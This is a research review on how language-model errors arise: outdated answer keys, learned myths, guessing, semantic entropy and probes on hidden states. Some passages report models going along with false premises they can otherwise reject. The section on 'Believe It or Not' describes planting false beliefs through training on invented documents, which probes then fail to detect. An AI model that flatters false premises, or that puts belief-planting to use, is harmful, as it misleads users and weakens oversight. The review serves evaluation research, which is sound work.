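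Other recent scores are harder to interpret. In May 2026, the top TruthfulQA score on the LLM-Stats leaderboard was 66.9%, for Granite 3.3 8B, a small model from IBM. This suggests that the developers of the largest models aren't submitting scores. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. They attribute this to its inclusion in training text. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, an entry in a Stanford database, marks the original multiple-choice version as not saturated, but its 150 models come from an older leaderboard.

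None of this refutes the original argument, which was about models that only learn to imitate text. Chatbots also go through fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues recommended instead of relying on size. A fair retest would need recent models of several sizes that had only been pretrained, on text that left out TruthfulQA and the many pages discussing it.

### Wrong answers that aren't learned myths

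A model that gives a false answer from TruthfulQA's list may have learned the myth from its training text, but it could also have arrived at the same answer in other ways.

A model that states a common misconception may be guessing instead of repeating something it read. GPT-3 said that Californians are not allowed to marry a first cousin, which is false. Many other American states ban such marriages, so a model could make this mistake by generalising from true statements about those states, without having read the false claim about California. Models differ in how often they guess. Bang and colleagues asked models about things that don't exist, such as invented medicines and shops, so the models had nothing to recall. Mistral 7B treated them as real 86% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 7% of the time.

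The wording of a question can also prompt a false answer. The question "Who really caused 9/11?" reads like the title of a conspiracy page, and GPT-3 blamed the US government. It might have given the standard account if the question had left out "really". Another question asks how to defend yourself in real life against a suspected vampire. GPT-3 suggested inviting the vampire in and then staking them, which is a plausible way to continue a horror story.

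Other questions contain a false premise. One asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. There are no such rules, but a model that accepts the premise has to name some, and GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Rewording the question doesn't help identify these cases, because the new version usually keeps the premise.

### When models go along with claims they know are false

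Guo and colleagues built a test called EchoMist to study false premises directly. It includes questions like "How far should you live from 5G towers to avoid radiation?", which assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation. They spent more than 180 hours reading over 26,000 chatbot conversations to find 309 suitable questions. They took another 222 from social media posts about claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, and used GPT-4 to write 2,160 more. About three-quarters of the questions assume the false claim, while the rest ask about it openly.

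They tested 15 models, and a language model graded each reply from 1 (accepts or reinforces the claim) to 5 (corrects it fully). Its grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 70. When the question assumed the claim was true, Llama 3.1 70B reinforced it in 57% of replies, GPT-4 in 37.3% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the group, in 25.8%. All 15 did much better when asked directly whether the claim was true.

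Guo and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge by asking some of them to label claims as true or false, with "I don't know" as a third option. They paired every false claim with a true one, so that a model couldn't score well by calling everything false, and varied the wording and the order of the options. Llama 3.1 70B was right 81.8% of the time.

Llama made too few errors on the quiz to explain the 57%. Even if all its mistakes were in the half of the quiz about false claims, it would have failed to recognise only about 36% of those claims. This comparison is rough because some claims appear in more questions than others. Still, in many cases Llama had apparently recognised a claim as false in the quiz but went along with it in conversation. A tester who saw only the conversation might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the falsehood.

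Models did even worse on newer claims. Guo and colleagues compared claims that first appeared before 2024 with claims from 2025, most of which were too recent to be in the models' training text. On the 2025 claims, most models got the lowest grade in more than 70% of replies. The models can't have learned most of these claims, or corrections to them, in training, so the false statement must usually have come from the question. The two groups of claims may differ in other ways, such as topic, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the training cutoff.

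A model's lack of knowledge seems to matter for older claims too. Guo and colleagues measured how unsure three open models were about each claim in the quiz. The less certain a model was about a claim, the worse it tended to handle questions that assumed the claim was true. Fine-tuning can help. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers had trained it on questions with false premises, spotted and corrected over 12% more of the false claims than Llama did.

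A tester can ask about each claim twice, once in an open question and once in a question that assumes the claim is true. If a model rejects the claim the first way but accepts it the second, it is probably going along with the question's premise. If it asserts the claim both times, learned misinformation is a better explanation, though the model may still be guessing.

### How an answer key goes out of date

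A tester using an old answer key can also mistake a correct answer for a myth. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied TruthfulQA and four other tests. They picked out the questions whose answers can change over time and searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. They compared these with both the answer keys and the answers of eight models.

Suppose a test has N time-sensitive questions. For question i, let kᵢ be the answer in the key, cᵢ the current answer and mᵢ the model's answer. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

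Dataset Drift Score = (1/N) Σ 1{kᵢ ≠ cᵢ}

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/N) Σ 1{mᵢ = cᵢ and mᵢ ≠ kᵢ}

Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/N) Σ (1{mᵢ = cᵢ} − 1{mᵢ = kᵢ})

The drift score is the share of keys that no longer match the current answer. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the key is outdated. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key, so it is positive if the model is more up to date than the test.

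One question in the SelfAware test is which country has the most people. The answer key lists China, but the correct answer is now India. The table shows what this question adds to each sum before the sum is divided by N.

| Model's answer | Drift | Misleading | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The alignment gap distinguishes a current answer from an outdated one on a single question, but current and outdated answers cancel out when the gap is averaged across questions. An average gap near zero could mean that the model never gives outdated answers or gives them as often as current ones. Subtracting the average gap from the misleading rate resolves this ambiguity by giving the share of questions on which the model matches only the old key.

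Of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, 160 are time-sensitive, and 59 of those (36.88%) had outdated answer keys by July 2025. Llama 3 8B gave a current answer that the old key would mark wrong on 13 questions, and an outdated answer that the old key would mark correct on 25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the figures were 37 and 12. If all of these questions are among the 59, Llama gave the outdated answer about twice as often as the current one, while GPT-4o mini gave the current answer about three times as often as the outdated one.

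These counts are approximate. When Jiang and colleagues had people check 105 of the web answers, 89.52% were accurate. A wrong web answer can make a correct answer key look outdated. A key may also have been wrong or too vague from the start, rather than outdated.

Outdated text in a prompt affects a model much as a false premise does. BoolQ, another of the five tests, supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question. GPT-4o mini's alignment gap was 4.44 percentage points without the passages and −14.89 with them, so the model followed outdated passages even though it could often give the current answer without them.

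Other reviews found different faults in TruthfulQA's answer key. Yang and colleagues checked all 817 questions against sources such as government websites and changed 238 entries. Some answers were outdated, and others were missing. For example, the key accepted Miami and New York as cities that get more rain than Seattle, but not Chicago or Dallas, which Yang and colleagues added.

Bang and colleagues examined the multiple-choice version, in which the model's answer is usually the option whose words it gives the highest probability. They concluded that more than 200 of the Llama 3.1 405B answers marked wrong could have been right. One question is what "WIKI" stands for, and according to the answer key, it doesn't stand for anything. Llama's answer, that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", is true but was marked wrong.

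Another question is about which Asian countries have legal cannabis, and the answer key lists recreational use as illegal in all of them. Thailand decriminalised the drug after TruthfulQA came out and later reversed course, so the key was wrong for a time. A model that names Thailand today may be giving an outdated answer, but TruthfulQA can't mark it as such because it sorts answers only into true and false.

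### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that answers correctly may have learned the test rather than rejected the myth. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines it to include paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions in the training text, so removing only exact copies doesn't eliminate it.

There is evidence of contamination on TruthfulQA, but it varies by model. *PaCoST* (2024) checked whether models were more confident on the original questions than on reworded ones. It found signs of contamination in all six benchmarks it examined, including TruthfulQA, though not for every model. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested whether models could guess the text of a hidden answer option. On TruthfulQA, Google's Gemma 7B came close enough to the original wording for the researchers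 to count it as contaminated, while Llama 3.2 1B showed almost no overlap.

The answer options can also reveal which answer is correct. In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, a test-taker could rule out options that paraphrased each other or pick the odd one out. After the researcher Alex Turner described this flaw in a post, TruthfulQA's creators released the version with two options. Their announcement, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reported that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that they hadn't been using this shortcut much.

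In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues showed that the newer version has a similar weakness. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones without using the questions or the meanings of the words. Its six features included the length of the answer, the number of negations and how often hedging words like "may" appeared. It was 68.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

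Negation was the most useful clue. According to the project page, also called *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, since the natural reply to a myth is often "No". But a model could score well above chance by favouring cautious denials, regardless of what it had learned about the myths.

Namjoo and colleagues note that Chandak and colleagues had earlier trained a small language model to choose between the two options without seeing the question, and that it reached 83% accuracy. That result is weaker evidence about wording than the result from the six features, because a language model may use what it has already learned about which answers are false, information that the six features don't contain.

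To test whether the clues do harm, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers sounded cautious and the true ones were blunt. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of several language models, using TruthfulQA's answers as examples of truth and falsehood. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.7% on the new pairs, far below chance, so it had apparently learned style more than truth. When it was trained instead on 476 TruthfulQA pairs chosen to remove the clues, its score rose to 45.0%, which is still no better than guessing.

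### What a joint test would need

TruthfulQA can't distinguish outdated answers from learned myths, and a test based only on dated records contains no myths. A test that covered both would need four kinds of answer to each question: the current one, one that used to be correct, a documented false belief, and a wrong answer that is neither outdated nor a known myth. It should also offer "I don't know" as an option.

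In the earlier example, B coached the team until 2023 and C has coached it since. Suppose several newspapers wrongly reported in 2023 that D had got the job. Suppose also that E coaches a rival club and nobody ever linked him to this one. A model with a 2024 cutoff that picks B is giving a stale answer, one that picks D may have learned the false report, and one that picks E is guessing.

A pattern over many questions is more informative than a single answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this, picking the current answer 60 times, the former one 20 times, the false belief 12 times and the neutral option 4 times, and answering "I don't know" to the other 4. If guesses fall equally on the three wrong options, about 4 picks of each are guesses, which leaves about 16 stale answers and 8 learned falsehoods.

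This calculation works only if a guessing model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. They should therefore be similar in length and tone and equally well known, and none should be the only one phrased as a denial. The false belief needs a dated source from before the model's cutoff, or the model can't have learned it in training. Testers also have to recheck the current answers before each use. Because models sometimes pick the right answer from a list but give the old one in their own words, testers should also ask the questions without listed options.

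| Test | Current answer | Formerly correct answer | Documented false belief | Neutral wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Yes, unless the key is outdated | Not labelled | Yes | No |
| EchoMist | Yes, as a correction | No | Yes | No |
| EvoWiki | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TempoMed-Bench | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these tests has all four. TempoMed-Bench comes closest, lacking only the false belief. DYNAMICQA (2024) includes both changing and disputed facts, but in separate groups of questions. Another published benchmark may combine all four.

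Suitable questions may be hard to find, because few have both an outdated answer and a separate popular misconception. An outdated answer can also become a misconception, as when parents still avoid peanuts because of advice that doctors have withdrawn. Medicine is probably the best place to start, since its guidelines are dated and fact-checkers have documented many health myths. Test writers would need to leave out any myth that was once official advice, because a model that repeated it could have learned it from the old advice or from people repeating the myth.

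## Confidence and hidden states

A model that names a team's former coach may have learned the name or guessed it. Tests with well-chosen wrong options can estimate how often each happens across many questions, but they can't show which happened in a particular answer. To try to tell, researchers measure how much the model's answers vary when they repeat a question and how much probability it gives to its words. They also examine its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

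### Asking the same question ten times

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing tends to give different answers when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In the simplest version, where p_g is the share of answers in group g,

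semantic entropy = −Σ p_g ln p_g.

The score is zero if all ten answers agree, and it rises as they spread across more groups.

In the earlier example, C replaced B as a team's coach in 2023, and several newspapers had wrongly reported that D got the job. Suppose E, F, G and H have never been connected to the team.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C ten times | 0 | Correct |
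| B ten times | 0 | Stale answer |
| D ten times | 0 | Absorbed misinformation |
| B six times, C four times | 0.67 | Learned both names |
| E four times, F three, G two, H one | 1.28 | Guessing |

The last row works out as −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

A high score suggests guessing, but a score of zero is consistent with a correct answer, an outdated one or a learned falsehood. Farquhar and colleagues say they looked only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and set aside errors that a model makes consistently because its training text was wrong. Some guesses also score low, because one name can be so much more plausible than the rest that the model picks it every time.

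They reported their results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Guesses may make up a different share of errors in newer models.

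Stale answers are harder to catch this way. Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile, and this missed 55% of the answers that named someone who had left before the model's cutoff. The models were somewhat less sure of these stale answers than of correct ones, so the paper's description of them as confident errors is only partly right. Only 31% of the stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were equal. The flag also caught 45% of the stale answers, while chance alone would have caught 20% if the flag covered a fifth of all answers. The models may have been less sure because a successor's name in the training text competed with the old one.

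### Stable, changing and disputed facts

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty reveals that kind of competition. They grouped 5,689 questions by whether the facts were stable, changing or disputed, and put them to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.

They classed a fact as stable if its Wikidata entry had never been edited and as changing if it had been edited several times. This is a rough guide, since an editor may be fixing a mistake instead of recording a change, and an outdated entry that nobody has edited will look stable.

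For disputed facts, they searched the edit histories of articles from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for reversions, where one editor changes a word and the next edit restores the earlier text. The two competing words became the two possible answers. They dropped edits by anonymous users, to exclude vandalism, and swaps between near-synonyms. A language model wrote the questions and people checked them, though the checkers' agreement was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

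How a model handles disputed facts is weak evidence of how it handles hoaxes, because a disputed answer isn't necessarily false. Marjanović and colleagues wanted controversies in which each side had evidence, and they tried to keep misinformation out. They treated neither answer as correct, so they could score a model's accuracy on these questions only after giving it a passage to follow.

The table shows the average semantic entropy without a passage, and how often a passage led the model to give an answer it hadn't given before.

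| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy: stable | 17.7 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Entropy: changing | 17.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Entropy: disputed | 19.0 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Adopted the passage's answer: stable | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Adopted the passage's answer: changing | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Adopted the passage's answer: disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

(These entropies are larger than in the coach example because the formula uses the probabilities of whole answers, not shares out of ten.)

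Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more internal conflict over facts that can vary, but the entropy figures only partly support this. Llama 2 was slightly less uncertain about changing facts than about stable ones, and Qwen2 was about as uncertain about disputed facts as about stable ones. Without a passage, the models answered only 7–13% of the stable and changing questions correctly, so most of their uncertainty probably came from not knowing the answers, which would hide any effect of conflicting text.

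The results on correction are clearer. All three models adopted a passage's answer most often when the fact was stable, even though half the passages contained a substituted name. For Llama 2 on changing facts, the number of edits predicted resistance to the passage better than anything else measured, while the model's uncertainty about the question barely predicted it. This is a problem for fixing outdated answers by supplying a current page, because changing facts most need that correction.

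Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, found nearly the opposite. They sorted facts from 35 Wikidata relations by whether they have one permanent answer, several permanent answers (such as a country's neighbours) or an answer that can change (such as a footballer's club). The facts with several permanent answers are a useful control because a model trained on undated text reads that France borders Germany and that France borders Spain, much as it reads that a player is at one club and then at another.

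All six models in the study assigned a lower probability to the first word of their answer when the fact could change. Llama 2 averaged 0.55 on facts with one permanent answer, 0.41 on those with several and 0.28 on changeable ones. It was also much less accurate on the changeable ones, so some of the drop reflects missing knowledge. In the chat version of the same model, the averages were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. Fine-tuning had apparently raised the probabilities for nearly all answers, leaving smaller differences between the types of fact for a tester to use.

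Fierro and colleagues tested corrections by putting "Imagine that" and a new answer before the question. Four of the six models accepted the new answer most often when the fact was changeable. Llama 2 accepted it for 73% of changeable facts and 57% of facts with one permanent answer.

Marjanović and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two teams chose their facts. Fierro and colleagues used only facts that a model had already given correctly and confidently. The tasks also differ. Telling a model to imagine something is different from having it evaluate a source, and the Wikipedia passages in DYNAMICQA are closer to what a chatbot gets from a search.

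### How a linear probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word. This list is called a hidden state, and researchers can record it if they have the model's weights. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read one property from hidden states, such as whether a sentence is about the past. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

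p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. The researchers adjust w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones, without changing the language model. The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and states further along it score higher.

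Fierro and colleagues trained probes to tell changeable facts from permanent ones with several answers. The probes were between 74% and 88% accurate on types of relation that weren't in their training set, compared with 60% for a classifier that had only the words of the question templates. The hidden states therefore contain information about which sorts of fact tend to change, which is different from information about whether a particular fact has changed.

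The hidden state carries information about the question as well as the answer, so a probe can succeed by picking up anything in the question that happens to correlate with the label. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) add in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simpler classifier, using ten features of the visible answer text, matched or beat probes on hidden states in the usual setting, where the model writes its own answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that hidden states improved on signals in the output, but warns that a high score for a probe alone doesn't mean the improvement is large.

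### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect drift (change since the model's cutoff). They asked the six small models their 3,511 questions and recorded the hidden state at the first meaningful word of each answer. They used 80% of the facts for training and 20% for testing, and kept all questions about one fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't memorise the fact's label.

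The probe could do well just by using the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues' labelling program marks a question as drifted if the person who is the right answer for that year took up the position after the model's cutoff, so a question about 2015 can never be drifted for a model with a 2022 cutoff. With all years included, the probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. To limit the effect of the year, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probe again only on questions about years after the cutoff. AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93, which is the better range to use.

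Some of the shortcut probably remains, because a post has had longer to change hands by 2026 than by 2023. But when Elbadry and colleagues removed time-related words from the prompts, mean AUROC on the affected questions fell only from 0.919 to 0.881. Rephrasing the question also made little difference. The probe worked on kinds of facts it hadn't trained on too, with a mean AUROC of 0.821 when the researchers extended the data to 18 relations and held out one at a time.

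On the same task, eleven methods that measure confidence, consistency or truth averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Semantic entropy scored 0.54. These low scores count less against the methods than they appear to, because most of the methods are meant to find wrong answers, and the models also gave many wrong answers about unchanged facts. Even a perfect detector of wrong answers would do badly at separating drift from those other errors. The drift probe also had the advantage of being trained on drift labels. Elbadry and colleagues present the comparison as a test of whether drift is a different signal from doubt, not as a ranking of the methods.

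To test this more directly, they trained one probe for correctness and another for uncertainty, and compared their directions with the drift probe's. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The drift probe's cosines with the other two were at most 0.090 in size, with a median of 0.025. These low values are limited evidence that the probes detect different things, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or 0.02.

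Removing information from the hidden states is a stronger test. The researchers deleted ten directions that carried information about correctness and retrained the drift probe, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.006. Deleting ten uncertainty directions changed it by at most 0.005. This fits their conclusion that a model represents drift separately. But the same procedure showed little overlap (at most 0.020) between correctness and uncertainty, which are surely related, so the test may not be very sensitive.

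Another check compared two groups of wrong answers that each named a former holder of a post. In the first group, the post had changed hands after the cutoff, and in the second it hadn't. A probe that reacted only to old names would score both groups highly. In Llama 2, the drift probe's average score was 4.09 for the first group and −5.66 for the second, and the other five models showed the same pattern. The probe therefore responds to something about the fact, not just to the name in the answer.

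### Telling a former holder from an unmatched name

Because the drift probe doesn't show where a wrong answer came from, Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe on drifted facts only, to separate answers that named a former holder from answers that matched nobody in the answer history. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99. The two kinds of answer had looked much the same in the calculations that produced the output, so the result is the best evidence so far that a probe can use hidden states to tell a stale answer from a guess.

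This result rests on few examples. Each model gave between 18 and 190 such stale answers, and only a fraction of those were in the test set. For Qwen 2.5, which gave 18, the margin of error was ±0.11. The probe was also trained only on answers naming people who had left office before the cutoff. That excludes the plainest kind of outdated answer, which names the person who was in office at the cutoff and left later.

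Familiarity may explain much of the result. A model is more likely to have learned a former coach's name if the club is famous, so the stale answers probably concern better-known entities. The probe could then be detecting how familiar the club is. If the model had learned a false report, it would also associate a name with the club, and the probe might well group that answer with the stale ones.

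### How could a model register a change it never read about?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model has no need to represent. It found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. Hidden states are even less likely to show that an answer has become outdated because of a change after training, since the model's weights were fixed before the change happened.

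A model can learn how likely a change is. If a president elected in 2020 can't serve beyond 2024, text from 2022 is enough to show that someone else will hold the office in 2026. Football coaches seldom last long, and newspapers announce some successors months in advance.

Elbadry and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea with a formula that uses no hidden states. For a question about year t and a model with cutoff τ,

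score = 1 − e^(−ρ(t − τ)),

where ρ is how many times a year the answer changed before the cutoff. If a club changed coach four times in eight years, ρ is 0.5, and the score two years after the cutoff is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. For a company that changed owner once in 20 years, it is about 0.10.

On the 92% of questions where the answer had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence methods, and the drift probe reached 0.905. On the other 8%, where the formula scores every fact zero, the probe reached 0.777, so it detects more than past rates of change. The formula is a weak baseline, though, because it leaves out term limits, election dates and how long the current holder has been in office, all of which a model could have learned.

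Text from after the stated cutoff may also contribute, since developers' cutoff dates are approximate. Gaps in Wikidata could matter too. If nobody records a small club's new coach, the fact counts as unchanged, which would somewhat raise the measured accuracy of a probe that uses fame to predict which facts change.

To see how coverage affected the results, Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word like "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma isn't the training text of any of the six models, so these counts only approximate what the models saw. Still, the probe beat chance within every quarter, so fame alone can't explain its success. Its weaker results for rarely dated facts make sense if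 it depends on what a model learned about a post's history.

The drift probe is best understood as reading a forecast. A high score means a fact is the kind that has probably changed by the year in question, which is a good reason to look it up. It doesn't mean the model has registered the change or that its answer used to be true.

### The same question to two models

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. Their main evidence is an experiment with pairs of models. They chose facts whose holder changed between the two models' cutoffs, so each fact had drifted for the earlier model but not for the later one. They gave both models the same prompts and scored each model with its own drift probe. The earlier model scored higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases. They reason that fixed properties of the question can't explain the difference, because the prompts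 were identical.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two probes had learned different rules. Each trained on labels calculated from its own model's cutoff. Call the labels y_A for the earlier model and y_B for the later one. The experiment includes only facts for which

y_A = 1 and y_B = 0.

Any two classifiers that fit their labels well will score these facts higher for A than for B, whatever information they use.

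The experiment would find a difference even if it used the same model in both roles. A researcher could record Llama 2's hidden states once, then train one probe on them with labels for a 2022 cutoff and another with labels for a 2024 cutoff. For a position whose holder changed in 2023, the first probe would learn to answer "drifted" and the second "not drifted".

It's also unclear whether the probes had been trained on some of these facts. The largest comparison used 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of 3,511 would be only about 700, and Elbadry and colleagues don't say that the questions were held out. Success rates near 99% are surprisingly high for probes whose AUROC on new facts was between 0.80 and 0.93, which makes some overlap with the training facts more likely.

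The one-model version would be a good control. If it gave a much weaker result than two real models, the difference would have to come from the models. Another control would train a classifier on the question text alone, with the same labels. Similar controls have cast doubt on claims about self-knowledge before. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes made for one model. The drift probe's results on held-out facts still stand, and a forecast can still be useful for deciding when to search.

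### Probes for truth

A drift probe cannot detect errors like the myth that Edison invented the light bulb, because the correct answer never changed. Researchers have tried to detect falsehood itself with truth probes. One of the best known is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), a classifier trained on a model's hidden states for statements labelled true or false.

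Contrast-consistent search needs no such labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method relies on the logical relation between a statement and its negation. If "Edison invented the light bulb" gets a probability of 0.9, then "Edison did not invent the light bulb" should get about 0.1. The method searches the hidden states for a direction that gives such matching pairs across many statements, while avoiding the solution that assigns 0.5 to both. But a myth that a model has learned thoroughly can pass this test as easily as a truth, because giving the myth 0.9 and its denial 0.1 is also consistent.

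Truth probes attracted attention because they sometimes contradict what the model writes. Liu and colleagues describe a model that put a 70% probability on "yes" when asked if the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden states gave "yes" a 90% chance of being wrong. Some researchers took such cases as a sign that models know the truth but state something else.

Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions to see how often a probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. For GPT-J, the gap was less than 1 percentage point on one set and 20 on another. But confident disagreements of this kind were common on only one of the three sets. Mostly, either the model or the probe was unsure, and the probe was more accurate because its probabilities were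 better calibrated. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct answers improved accuracy more than probing did on two of the three sets.

These probes also may not measure truth in general. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites findings that signals of truthfulness transfer poorly between datasets, and warns that a probe may learn the task itself. One example is the classifiers that had apparently learned the style of TruthfulQA's answers.

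### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) developed a method for telling whether a model that answered wrongly lacked the right answer or had it but failed to give it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times. They counted a model as ignorant if the correct answer never appeared and as knowing the answer if it appeared all six times. They excluded questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

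They then repeated the questions a model knew in four less neutral settings. One added only an instruction to be factual. Another put the request in the voice of an invented persona, and a third described a weak student named Bob taking a hard test. In the harshest setting, three other questions, each with a wrong answer, came first. A wrong answer in any of these settings counted as an error made despite knowledge.

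Such errors made up 4% to 24% of the answers to questions the models could answer correctly, with the highest rates when wrong answers came first. Even the instruction to be factual produced some. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the neutral prompt, but placed it in the Pacific when told to be accurate. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), a follow-up, looked for cases where the model also gave its wrong answer with high certainty, after removing synonyms and other near-misses.

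Simhi and colleagues added a line telling the model to be accurate despite any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but no more than about 3% of those it made from ignorance. A linear classifier could also sort hidden states into ignorance, error despite knowledge and correct answers with accuracy well above chance.

Like the earlier test that rephrases the question, this method doesn't separate stale answers and learned myths from invented answers. If the right answer never appears, it counts all three as ignorance. It can even count a model as ignorant when the model has learned the newer fact, as with the models that kept giving the old Vietnamese province unless the question included a date.

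### Falsehoods that a model has absorbed

A truth probe should detect when a model agrees with a claim that conflicts with what it has learned. It may not detect a falsehood that is itself part of what the model has learned.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this on falsehoods they planted by training Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that treated a false claim as true. They trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and checked that it worked on other sets of simple statements. Then they applied it to the planted claims and the truths those claims replaced. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classed the falsehood as true and the truth as false. This reversal was uncommon only for the most blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

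The probe made similar mistakes when Slocum and colleagues put the false claim in a persuasive prompt without changing the weights. Yet models given such prompts often stopped asserting the claim when questioned, while the trained models mostly kept asserting it. A "true" reading can therefore come from the prompt, so it doesn't show that a claim is stored in the weights.

A stricter version tested whether any direction could expose the planted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on these and 20 facts they hadn't planted, leaving out one of the 60 each time to test on. The probes now caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour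 in 2022.

The false claims the probe missed were the most plausible ones, and the model had read little or nothing against them. A false report about a recent appointment is similar in both respects. Even when the probe succeeded, it may have been partly picking up traces of the invented documents' wording, which included unusually many words expressing surprise. Someone investigating a real chatbot also wouldn't have a list of known falsehoods to train the probe on.

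Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar pattern with a different tool. They translated the hidden states of Qwen3-8B into words and measured how strongly words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared as the model processed a claim. These words appeared when the original model processed false claims. In models trained to accept one falsehood, they still appeared for other false claims but not for that one. Training on a falsehood seems to remove the internal signal that the claim is false, while leaving the signal for other false claims in place.

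Falsehoods learned from ordinary training text may behave somewhat differently from those studied by Slocum and colleagues, who used tens of thousands of documents that all supported one story. Popular myths come with corrections, and a model that has read both a myth and its corrections might repeat the myth and still carry some internal sign that it is false. However, *Masked by Consensus* cites work in which models that recalled incorrect knowledge had hidden states indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. There is little reason to expect a truth probe to help with a falsehood that went unchallenged in the training text.

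### Stale answers against misinformed ones

No published study appears to have tested whether a probe can tell stale answers from misinformed ones. The second probe of Elbadry and colleagues comes closest, but it compares stale answers with names that match nobody on record. Simhi and colleagues classify both kinds of error as ignorance, and Slocum and colleagues compare planted falsehoods with truths.

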